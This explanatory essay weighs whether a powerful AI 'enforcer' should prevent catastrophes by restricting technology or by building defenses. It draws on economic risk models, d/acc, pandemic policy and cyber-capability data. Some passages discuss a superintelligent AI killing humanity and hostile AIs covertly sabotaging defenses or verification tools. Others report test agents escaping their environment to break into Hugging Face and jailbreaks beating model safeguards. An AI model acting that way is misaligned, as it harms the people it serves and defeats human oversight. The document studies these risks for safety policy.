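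Growth might reduce the need for restrictions by making defenses affordable. Clancy lists signs that rich countries have been moving toward safety for decades. Health takes up a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

The world seems to have plenty of room to spend more on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk alone is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. By comparison, one estimate puts the world's spending specifically on existential risk at about $100 million in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates safety efforts, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of preparing for smaller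 disasters.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that halting technological progress can be more dangerous than continuing it. If existing technology carries a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe every year, a civilization that stops there has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. This improves the chance of long-term survival only if the yearly risk eventually falls toward zero fast enough, because otherwise catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, however fast technology advances.

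They think the risk might fall because people get richer. In their main model, technology makes life more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety. Poor societies give up little because they need the money. Rich ones give up more because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The risk therefore rises at first and later falls, as pollution does in some countries. In one simulation, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall around 2050. Civilization has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so faster growth helps very little in this example.

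People in the model may also have little freedom to use new technology, because society can give up consumption for safety by banning risky methods of production as well as by paying for defenses. With the simulation's numbers, potential consumption eventually grows by 2 per cent a year, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that growth reduces risk partly by making severe regulation come sooner. An enforcer could follow their advice by letting science advance quickly while forbidding more and more uses of it.

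Several of the model's assumptions might be wrong. One is that a society can always lower the risk by holding its consumption constant and spending all its gains from new technology on safety. Another is that policymakers balance consumption against safety sensibly. A third is that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which only the dangerous technologies speed up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

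Growth also looks less safe if the danger comes from making discoveries, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from living with existing technology. If each discovery carries the same risk at any pace of research, going faster doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping research would reduce it. If a faster pace makes each discovery more dangerous, speeding up can increase the total. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive" and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter article, the safest rate is always above zero if existing technology poses any risk.

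The forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that faster growth probably wouldn't help if the worst danger is still ahead and very great, as it might be with advanced AI. It suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety instead, without slowing growth. A commenter in the 2019 online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. An enforcer that could prevent wars might remove much of it, so growth could do more for safety than it does today.

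Clancy compares the benefits of faster science with the danger of engineered pandemics. Faster science would still be worthwhile if science's new dangers killed less than about 0.15 per cent of people a year, or 12 million today, and could not end civilization. In the forecasts Clancy considers most reliable, the toll is well below that. These forecasts come from a tournament in which subject experts debated with "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting short-term events.

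The possibility of extinction changes the answer. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, faster science is a mistake on the experts' figures for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare, but on the superforecasters' figures only for someone who values the future enormously. Defenses that contained 99.3 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise cause extinction would reduce the experts' figure to the superforecasters'. So even if the experts are right, good defenses could remove most of this argument for slowing science.

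But an enforcer could make stagnation much safer than it is in these models. If it dismantled every nuclear weapon, controlled every dangerous laboratory, and reduced the risk from existing technology to one in a million a year, a civilization that stopped advancing at that point would have about a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. The risk of stagnation would then be a weak reason to allow research, and the stronger reasons would be the cures, wealth and knowledge it brings. The enforcer's designers would have to write those benefits into its mandate, or at least set a deadline for lifting each restriction.

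## Would defenses limit the enforcer's power or extend it?

An enforcer that relied on defenses could leave research alone, but the defenses might give it a different kind of power. If it ran every disease-monitoring station, wrote every software patch and made every vaccine, it would know a great deal about people, and they would depend on it for their safety. It could punish a rebellious city by leaving it unprotected. Other defenses would limit the enforcer's power, because a city with clean air and secure software is harder for anyone to attack, including the enforcer.

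### Passive and active defenses

Passive defenses, which work without anyone watching or responding, give their provider little power. An air filter keeps removing viruses, and a proof about a program stays valid, even if the AI that supplied them disappears. An active defense such as a network monitor has to read traffic, identify apparent attacks and disconnect the computers involved. Whoever runs it can see who communicates with whom and could disconnect a computer for other reasons.

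Active defenses are also harder to supervise because they have to act fast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that when automated systems attack and defend faster than people can deliberate, defenders may have less time to understand an incident before its consequences spread. People could review a monitor's decisions afterward, but the defense would be too slow if they had to approve each one first.

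How much power a defense gives its provider depends on who can inspect it, what happens when the provider switches it off, and whether the provider can withhold it from particular people:

| Defense | Who can inspect it | If the enforcer switches off its support | Can the enforcer withhold it from one group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters and lamps | Anyone with a suitable meter | They work until they wear out | Only by refusing to supply equipment or spare parts |
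| Verified software | Anyone who can run the proof checker | Existing copies keep working | Hardly, because people can copy it |
| Sewage sequencing | Laboratories with their own samples | New outbreaks go unnoticed | Yes, by not sharing warnings |
| Network monitoring | Whoever can read its code and records | Protection stops at once | Yes, one computer at a time |
| Centrally made vaccines | Scientists with laboratories and trial data | There are no doses against the next virus | Yes, one person at a time |

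These answers depend on who owns the equipment as well as on the technology. A city with its own sequencing machines could test its own sewage and send the enforcer only a warning when it found something. But an ultraviolet lamp that the enforcer could turn off over the internet would give it as much leverage as a monitoring service would.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed the best-known plan for building defenses without concentrating power. He calls it d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It resembles differential technological development, but *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) adds the condition that protective technology must not give central authorities more power.

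Buterin defends the plan by considering what would happen without each part of it. If people speed up technology without favoring defense, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone becoming their permanent "protector." If they favor defense but accept central control, the central authority may itself cause the danger. He points out that research funded by several governments may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. If they try to slow technology down, whoever cheats gets ahead, unless the world is totalitarian. An AI enforcer could prevent the cheating, but it would be the kind of permanent protector that worries him.

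He illustrates d/acc with an imagined outbreak in 2042. Most people do nothing, because filtered air already slows the virus. Their pocket air testers get an update that lets them detect it, and some people put on a mask when the tester beeps. Thousands of the devices share their readings, using cryptography that hides who supplied them. Any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from public instructions. Only about 60 per cent of people take the basic precautions, but the virus disappears within two months. Some of these defenses are active, but no single authority runs them.

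In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied the idea to AI 2027, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI quietly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens and then kills them with a chemical trigger. Buterin thinks defenses could make such an easy victory much less likely. He suggests that transmission might fall by a factor of 4 with better air, by a factor of 3 if people were told immediately that they were infected, and by a factor of 1.5 with stronger immune systems in the airways.

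Together those measures would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. If someone with measles would normally infect 15 others, they would now infect about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. Without the testing, the factor would be only 6, and each infected person would infect 2.5 others. Buterin's plan therefore depends on knowing who is infected at any moment, which is very sensitive information. The plan would protect people's freedom only if they controlled the testers and the data.

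Buterin concludes that defenses should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". The second approach would require universal surveillance by a dominant power. He argues that this is unworkable when no such power exists, and that a powerful AI could take over top-down defenses and use them to attack. A system that can patch every computer can also install any other software on them. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of machines, and a hijacker could do worse. By contrast, someone who hijacked a building's air filters could do little more than stop them.

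Buterin's plan also requires that the AI in the scenario doesn't control the world's physical security, can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. A worldwide enforcer might break the first condition just by doing its job. In that sense d/acc is an alternative to an enforcer, although an enforcer could still build passive defenses and give them away.

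### Would anyone build them in time?

Replying to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that armoring the sheep is better when possible. But he points out that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He would decide case by case. The analogy is limited because police usually catch murderers after the crime, which would be too late for an attack that could kill billions. His reply is still fair where no armor exists, and Buterin says his own arguments about biology don't cover mirror life.

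Kokotajlo also thinks power might become too concentrated before the defenses exist. If the leading AI project has a six-month lead and its AI is hostile, he expects its rivals to lose, because the AI could think of an attack they had missed or sabotage their preparations. *reply to vitalik on d acc* raises the similar worry that a small advantage in intelligence might produce a very large advantage in attack. Tom Davidson, another participant in Kokotajlo's discussion, doubts that six months would matter much when physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. That delay would slow a hostile AI building factories as well as defenders installing air filters.

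Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubts that people build defenses in advance. He asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He also says that even after COVID-19, governments didn't shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in fast defenses. Germicidal lamps support his view, since they are nearly a century old and most buildings still don't have them. An enforcer with money and a mandate could do much better. This is a problem for d/acc, because its defenses would make people less dependent on a powerful central authority, but it might take such an authority to build them in time.

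Even then, people would have to trust what the enforcer built. The AI researcher Abram Demski points out that in the scenario, AIs would develop all the important defenses, so hostile AIs could fail to produce them or produce poor versions. Kokotajlo thinks they could do this without arousing suspicion by generously funding every defensive project except the ones that would stop a takeover.

Davidson suggests that the AI company's staff could test their AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defenses and having human experts draw up a separate list. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts had found, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replies that people would disagree about whether the omission was sinister or just a difference of opinion, so they would probably do nothing.

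An enforcer that sincerely tried to do its job would not sabotage defenses, but it might still prefer some to others. It would have good practical reasons to choose a monitoring network, which it could update instantly, over a million air filters it could not control. If it chose every project for such reasons, people could end up well protected from one another but completely dependent on the enforcer.

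Independent checks would help with simple defenses such as filters, because anyone can measure how many particles come out of one. Software is harder to check. Thane Ruthenis, in the same discussion, argues that if a hostile superintelligence gave people tools for checking its promises, even mathematically verifiable tools would be "poisoned", because the superintelligence would exploit bugs in the proof checker or mislead people about what the tools did. A very small proof checker leaves less room for bugs, but it can't detect whether people have misunderstood the specification.

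### Access that a provider can revoke

Defensive AI already gives some governments power over people who depend on it. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The models could find unknown software flaws and write attacks exploiting them, and someone had reportedly found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

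In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use this episode to argue that access to the best AI is becoming part of national cyber defense and that a foreign government can now take that access away. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos, the more specialized model. International users regained access to Fable on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

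Attackers may not lose anything when this happens, because they can use open-weight models or misuse commercial ones through ordinary accounts. In 2025, a state-sponsored group misused Anthropic's coding agent this way to spy on about 30 organizations. A country can therefore lose its best defensive tools while its enemies keep attacking it with tools that are nearly as good.

Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe two kinds of power a state can gain by controlling a network everyone needs. It can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). An enforcer that ran the world's active defenses would have both. It could also use them more precisely than the Department of Commerce did, for example by cutting off one city while still protecting its neighbors. In the Commerce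 case, Anthropic had to disable its models for everyone, so Americans lost access too, which gave their government a reason to relent.

Countries can prepare for losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they keep their own copies of open-weight models, along with the computers to run them, which might cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A foreign government can't switch off a model that a country stores and runs itself. But the country needs enough hardware to run it. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialized processors. A stored model also falls further behind the newest attacks over time.

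The same reasoning applies to physical supplies. Suppose a country has six months' worth of medicines and spare parts but would need two years to build factories of its own. If the enforcer cut off supplies, the country would go 18 months without protection. To remove the enforcer's leverage, the country would have to quadruple its reserves or learn to build the factories in six months.

People usually respond to this kind of dependence by building an alternative. The United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals until 2000, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built the Galileo satellite system partly for this reason, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and Russia and China have their own systems. But people might not be allowed to build an alternative to an AI enforcer, because a comparable AI could overpower it. Neyman's night watchman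 has orders to stop anyone from creating such an AI.

Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the June order is a single case. Some critics think such controls are futile, because the US tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely gave up by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a control can do real harm for months or years before it fails.

### Shields that make attacking safer

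Even a passive defense can threaten other people. A missile shield can make a nuclear first strike more tempting, and protection from disease could similarly make a biological attack safer for the attacker. A country that had vaccinated its own people against a virus could release it abroad with much less fear of an outbreak at home.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a 2026 essay from the blog The Course Correct, argues that people overlook this danger because they talk about a single balance between offense and defense. Each pair of opponents has two balances, one for each direction of attack. In the essay's example, Nationplace is mountainous, so Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace to seize half of it, an offense-to-defense balance of 3 to 1. Countryland is so exposed that it would have to spend six times as much as Nationplace to defend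 itself, a balance of 1 to 6.

Multiplying the two gives a "compound" balance of 3 × 1/6, or 1 to 2. When the balance is below 1, both countries have reason to prefer attack, including Countryland, which is bad at attacking but even worse at defending.

Countryland then builds strong walls along its borders. Its defense now costs no more than Nationplace's attack, so the compound balance rises to 3 to 1, and neither country has much reason to attack the other. But a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon. It had never used the weapon because the disease would have spread back across the border, and the walls now make that less likely. In the essay's example, the balance between Countryland and Stateground becomes 1 to 50, so the average of the two balances favors attack by about 4 to 1, although, according to the essay, nobody knows the right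 way to average balances.

The example depends on the walls stopping nearly all travel, because a few infected travelers could still carry a contagious virus home. Uneven defenses against disease are a more realistic danger. Suppose one country's clean air, respirators and isolation keep a virus to 0.6 new infections per case, while its neighbor has only clean air and each case there leads to 2.5 more. The first country could attack the second with the virus and expect any outbreak at home to die out. The danger would pass once the neighbor had the same protection, but an enforcer that equipped one country years before the other would create it in the meantime.

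Better defense can also make war between states worse at first. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. If one state attacks and the other defends, then:

Attacker's chance of winning = m × A / (m × A + D)

A and D are the attacker's and defender's forces, and m measures the advantage of offense. With equal forces, the attacker has a 25 per cent chance of winning when m is 1/3, 50 per cent when m is 1 and 75 per cent when m is 3.

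States do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. They do worst when neither side has much of an advantage, because extra forces then make the most difference and states spend the most on them. If both sides have equal forces, an attacker that adds 1 per cent to its army raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points when neither side has an advantage (m = 1), but by only about 0.08 points when defense has a large advantage (m = 10).

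Wars also last longer when offense has no advantage. In a version of the model where a war is a series of operations, each operation has an even chance of ending in stalemate when m is 1, so a war takes two operations on average. When m is 10, the average is 1.1. Wars would be longest when defense has a large advantage, but then states rarely have a reason to start one.

An enforcer that gradually strengthened every country's defenses might therefore pass through the worst stage on the way to the best one. But this result assumes that the winner of a war survives to benefit from the peace. It doesn't apply to a war that kills most of the people on both sides, or to terrorists who have no territory to win or lose. Bressler and colleagues also note that for the many countries with nuclear weapons or an ally's nuclear protection, war may be too harmful to be worth starting, whatever the balance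 between offense and defense, though effective missile defenses would weaken that restraint.

### Would a dominant enforcer escape the problem?

In a "security dilemma", one state makes itself safer in a way that makes other states less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traces this problem to the lack of an international sovereign. An AI enforcer would fill part of that role. If it could reliably stop invasions and biological attacks, no country would need to fear its neighbor's defenses, and all of them could spend much less on arms.

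Bressler and colleagues describe how three warlords unified Japan after more than a century of civil war, which led to over 250 years of relative peace. But they don't conclude that the whole world should be a single state. Their model leaves out personal freedom and the benefits of political competition, and they warn that a bad regime becomes more entrenched when it controls more territory.

An enforcer would end most of the danger between states by creating a new imbalance of power between itself and everyone else. Like a country behind a perfect shield, it would face no threat of retaliation. Rost's proposal addresses this by letting human institutions suspend or dissolve the system, but they could hardly use that right if people can't survive without its defenses.

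Suppose 100 million people have a dangerous capability and one in a million of them tries to misuse it each year. There would be about eight attempts a month. If every defense is active and stops working when people suspend the enforcer, a one-month suspension could lead to eight disasters. If passive defenses keep containing 99 per cent of attacks, the chance of any disaster that month is only about 8 per cent. The risk would then be low enough for people to suspend the enforcer if they had a good enough reason, and the enforcer would have this information.

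People could also use passive defenses to keep the enforcer out. A city might run software nobody can break into, encrypt its messages, and test its own sewage without sharing the results. It might just value its privacy, but it could also be hiding a weapons laboratory. The enforcer would be far too strong to fear an attack on itself, but its job is to stop catastrophes everywhere, so it might ask for the sewage data or a secret way into the software. If the city refused, the enforcer and the people it protects would face the security dilemma again, because the refusal would give the enforcer more reason to suspect the city, and insisting would give the city more reason to keep the enforcer out.

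Good defenses elsewhere would make the dispute less serious. If clean air and vaccines in the rest of the world would stop almost any virus the city could make, the enforcer could leave the city alone. It could not do so if the city were making mirror bacteria, because nothing outside the city could contain them once they escaped.

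## How could an enforcer combine restriction with defense?

An enforcer could restrict a dangerous technology temporarily, build a defense in the meantime, and then lift the restriction. This applies differential technological development, a principle Bostrom introduced in 2002, to a single threat. The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive more than the overall pace. For example, a vaccine is more useful if it is ready before anyone can make the virus, because it might then prevent a pandemic instead of only helping to end one.

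Besides defenses, *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) recommends speeding up technologies that make a dangerous one safer and technologies that replace it. For example, smokestack filters make coal power safer, air purifiers defend people against the smoke, and solar panels replace coal. Replacements are especially useful to an enforcer because they lead people to give up the dangerous technology by choice.

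In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt describes applying the principle to his own work. In 2013 he realized that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could power a gene drive, which spreads an engineered trait through a wild species over many generations. A gene drive might help eradicate malaria, but it might also make a species collapse. Esvelt told nobody until he was confident that defenders would have the advantage. Gene drives spread slowly, sequencing reveals them easily, and a second drive can overwrite the first. His laboratory tested overwriting in its first experiment and published the result only because it worked.

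### Delay, Detect, Defend

Esvelt's plan for pandemics extends this approach to the whole world. He estimates that perhaps 30,000 people have the skills to build a virus from its published genome. In 2022 they didn't know which virus to build, because nobody had publicly identified one likely to cause a new pandemic. But some researchers hoping to prevent natural outbreaks were looking for such viruses in animals and planned to publish a ranked list.

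The "delay" part of the plan would keep that knowledge, and the DNA needed to use it, out of reach until people everywhere could contain a pandemic virus. Its main measure is a treaty, modeled on the nuclear test ban, banning the handful of experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. Companies would screen every DNA order, which Esvelt expects to cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. Outside security experts would review research proposals, and laboratories would have to buy insurance against causing a catastrophe.

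Esvelt calculates that if each identified virus had a 1 per cent chance per year of being deliberately released, identifying them would kill about a hundred people for every one it saved. The 1 per cent is a guess, based partly on the case of Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who started a biological weapons program for the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1990. Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual suggests a similar danger. If one person in a million belongs to it, there is about a 3 per cent chance that at least one of the 30,000 does. Even if the true risk were a hundredth of Esvelt's figure, the research would do about as much harm as good.

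Esvelt argues that people developing vaccines and drugs don't need the banned experiments, so the treaty would not slow them down. Some virologists disagree, because knowing which animal viruses threaten people could help developers decide which vaccines to make first. Few terrorists could do the research themselves, so the treaty might only need to keep reputable laboratories from doing it for them. DNA screening has to be more complete, because an attacker could buy from any company that doesn't screen orders. In 2022 the companies that screened voluntarily supplied about 80 per cent of the market.

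While the delay lasted, governments would build sequencing networks to detect outbreaks, stockpile reliable respirators for essential workers, and install germicidal lights. The aim is to keep food, water, power, policing and health care running while the virus dies out. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a 2023 follow-up by Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and colleagues, also covers protective equipment and healthier buildings. Esvelt estimates that the whole plan would cost a tiny fraction of existing defense budgets. That may be optimistic given the current price of far-ultraviolet lamps. The ban would also have to hold until installation was finished.

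### What a delay is worth

A delay reduces risk by shortening the defense gap. If the chance of disaster is q in each month of a gap that lasts m months, then:

Chance of disaster during the gap = 1 − (1 − q)^m

Suppose q is 0.5 per cent and the defense will be ready 12 months after the attack becomes possible. The chance of disaster is then about 5.8 per cent. If a ban postpones the attack by eight months, the benefit depends on what defenders can do in that time:

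| Defensive work during the eight-month ban | Defense gap after the ban | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 4 months | 2.0 per cent |
| Continues at half speed | 8 months | 3.9 per cent |
| Stops | 12 months | 5.8 per cent |

A ban on virology could easily stop defensive work too, and then it would only postpone the danger. Research could also continue in secret. If that left a 0.1 per cent monthly chance of disaster during the ban, the total chance in the best case would be about 2.8 per cent instead of 2.0.

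Finishing the defense eight months sooner would reduce the risk as much as a perfect eight-month ban, without stopping any research. An enforcer therefore has good reason to try speeding up the defense first, though a ban is much quicker to put in place.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the monthly chance of disaster, which nobody knows for any real technology. Suppose the disaster would kill 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and the banned research would have saved a million lives a year. A ban that cut the risk from 5.8 to 2.0 per cent would save about 46 million lives on average, but about 670,000 people would die because the research was delayed. If the monthly chance were only 0.005 per cent, the same ban would save about 480,000 lives, fewer than the delay would lose.

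### How much time do restrictions buy today?

AI companies already restrict some of their models to give defenders time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through its Project Glasswing program. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* (2026).

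AISI, the British institute that tests AI models, reported comparable hacking skills in an OpenAI model 23 days later. That model was also closed, meaning its developer controlled access to it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, took longer. In July a security executive told SC Media that none of them was close to Mythos at writing working attacks. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the next month. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

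Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. But anyone determined enough can usually remove the safeguards from an open-weights model anyway.

Other measurements also put the lag at about half a year. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had reported a lag of about 4 months in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking for two models tested in 2026, down from 6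 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the lag has changed since the summer.

These figures are closer to an upper limit on how long restricting closed models can delay attackers. An attacker who steals a closed model or tricks it into helping doesn't have to wait for an open one.

The lead in ability is also fairly small. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every 5.7 months, and open models trail closed ones by the same 5.7 months. An attacker with the best open model can therefore handle tasks about half as long as those a defender can handle with the best closed model.

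Open models may make up for some of this by being cheap. In break-ins simulated by the testing company Vals, a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 per cent of its objectives for $17 to $46 per attempt, while an open model from DeepSeek achieved 73 per cent for $2 or $3, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. An attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

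Developers can also weaken an open model before they release it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to publish weights that advanced the frontier of hacking. The model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained with the material, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which are much of what a hacker needs, and anyone who downloads the model can train it on the missing material.

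Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that limits on a single model buy less time than policymakers suppose, because what a model can do depends partly on the software around it. They cite a set of 89 tasks on which the same model's success rate ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent, depending on that software. They accept that a restriction can delay particular attacks on particular products, and that getting the most out of a weaker model takes expertise. But governments and organized criminals have that expertise, and once someone publishes good software, others can use it. The need for expertise might help an enforcer more than it helps a government, since many people in the apocalyptic residual would presumably be working alone.

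Half a year is long enough to fix a browser but far too short to clean the air in most of the world's buildings. If the chance of disaster is 0.5 per cent a month, six extra months would cut the risk from a one-year gap from 5.8 to 3.0 per cent, but the risk from a ten-year gap only from about 45 to 44 per cent. Even when the time is long enough, slow patching can waste it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

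### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access means giving defenders a powerful capability before attackers can get it. A developer might publish a low-risk tool, offer a riskier one to vetted security researchers, and reserve the most dangerous for a few organizations that protect everyone else. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a program of this kind.

Defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. According to a paper summary reproduced by Mediafax, 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models. The gain was only about 40 per cent when the comparison was with 26 large firms from other countries. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so some of the difference may be due to other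 characteristics of those firms. These figures also don't measure how many of the disclosed flaws were fixed.

Restricting access to AI models to help defenders can leave some of them with weaker tools than their attackers. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones, according to a technology executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

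A hospital or a small water utility is even less likely to get early access, because vetting favors organizations with skilled security staff. When attackers catch up half a year later, an organization without early access will have had no head start. It may become a more attractive target if the big firms have used the time to secure themselves.

Some help can reach these organizations indirectly. If the maintainers of widely used software get access first, their fixes protect everyone who installs them. According to Mediafax's summary, outside researchers who used to look for flaws in the 13 firms' code moved on to other companies' software, so some of the benefit also spread without any plan. A trusted operator could test a hospital's network with the restricted model and give the hospital a list of repairs, without handing over the model. The hospital would still need someone to make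 the repairs. An enforcer could make them, but only with a kind of access to everyone's systems that would give it great power.

### Nonproliferation or resilience?

People who study these policies disagree about how much to rely on restriction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes combining nonproliferation with deterrence. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, and would protect the weights of powerful models from theft, to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. These measures would not stop a rival superpower, so the paper relies on deterrence for states. Any country that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, an arrangement the paper calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction."

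Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), prefer resilience. They doubt that governments can keep AI from spreading as it gets cheaper to build. They also worry that trying would leave AI under the control of a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. They would put more of the defenses where attacks arrive. An AI model that helps someone write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender and the links.

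Events in 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the spread is hard to stop. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for urgent action against AI-enabled attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that these agencies no longer think anyone can limit powerful hacking tools to benign users. But the restriction on Mythos gave defenders a few months, which they used to find thousands of flaws. Riegler and colleagues call restrictions on models necessary but insufficient.

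Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society over decades, because organizations are slow to adopt new technology. That would give people time to adapt to most of its effects. Slow adoption would help less against someone who wants to make a single virus, since that person doesn't have to wait for others to adopt AI.

An enforcer could track chips and laboratories everywhere, which weakens the objection that nonproliferation can't work. The objection about concentrated power would become much stronger, because one system would have the control that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a few companies having. Deterrence would also be hard to preserve. Other countries could hardly sabotage an enforcer that was already running, and if one country tried to build it alone, that would be the kind of project that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to attack.

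### A ban that can end

To keep a temporary ban from becoming permanent, an enforcer could state in advance what would end it. Suppose it adopted a version of Esvelt's test ban on these terms:

| Part of the order | Terms |
|---|---|
| Named threat | Experiments that show which viruses could start a pandemic. Other virology stays legal. |
| Defensive target | Monitoring detects a new virus by the time 1 person in 100,000 has it. Clean air, respirators and isolation would keep a virus that normally infects 5 people per case below 1. |
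| Review date | The ban expires after two years unless the outside body renews it, for at most two years at a time. |
| Outside body | Scientists whom national governments appoint, with their own laboratories. They can lift the ban at any time without the enforcer's consent. |

The outside body could check whether the target is being met without waiting for an outbreak. Its inspectors might secretly add harmless genetic material to the sewage of randomly chosen cities, in the amounts they would expect from a real virus. If the network detected the material in all of 59 separate tests, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 95 per cent of such releases. The inspectors could also visit a random sample of homes, buses and workplaces to test the air and check the supply of respirators.

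Past bans have ended, but on vaguer conditions. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They resumed most of them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it started again in 2017 after writing a new procedure for reviewing them. Its June 2026 order restricting access to Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The government lifted it after its own researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", as Riegler and colleagues recount. Officials had to improvise because they had no agreed way to measure the danger when they issued the order.

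A written target could still measure the wrong thing. A real virus might barely show up in sewage, and an attacker would have good reason to choose such a virus. An enforcer that wanted to pass the tests might also spend its money on sewage monitoring and neglect defenses that nobody was measuring.

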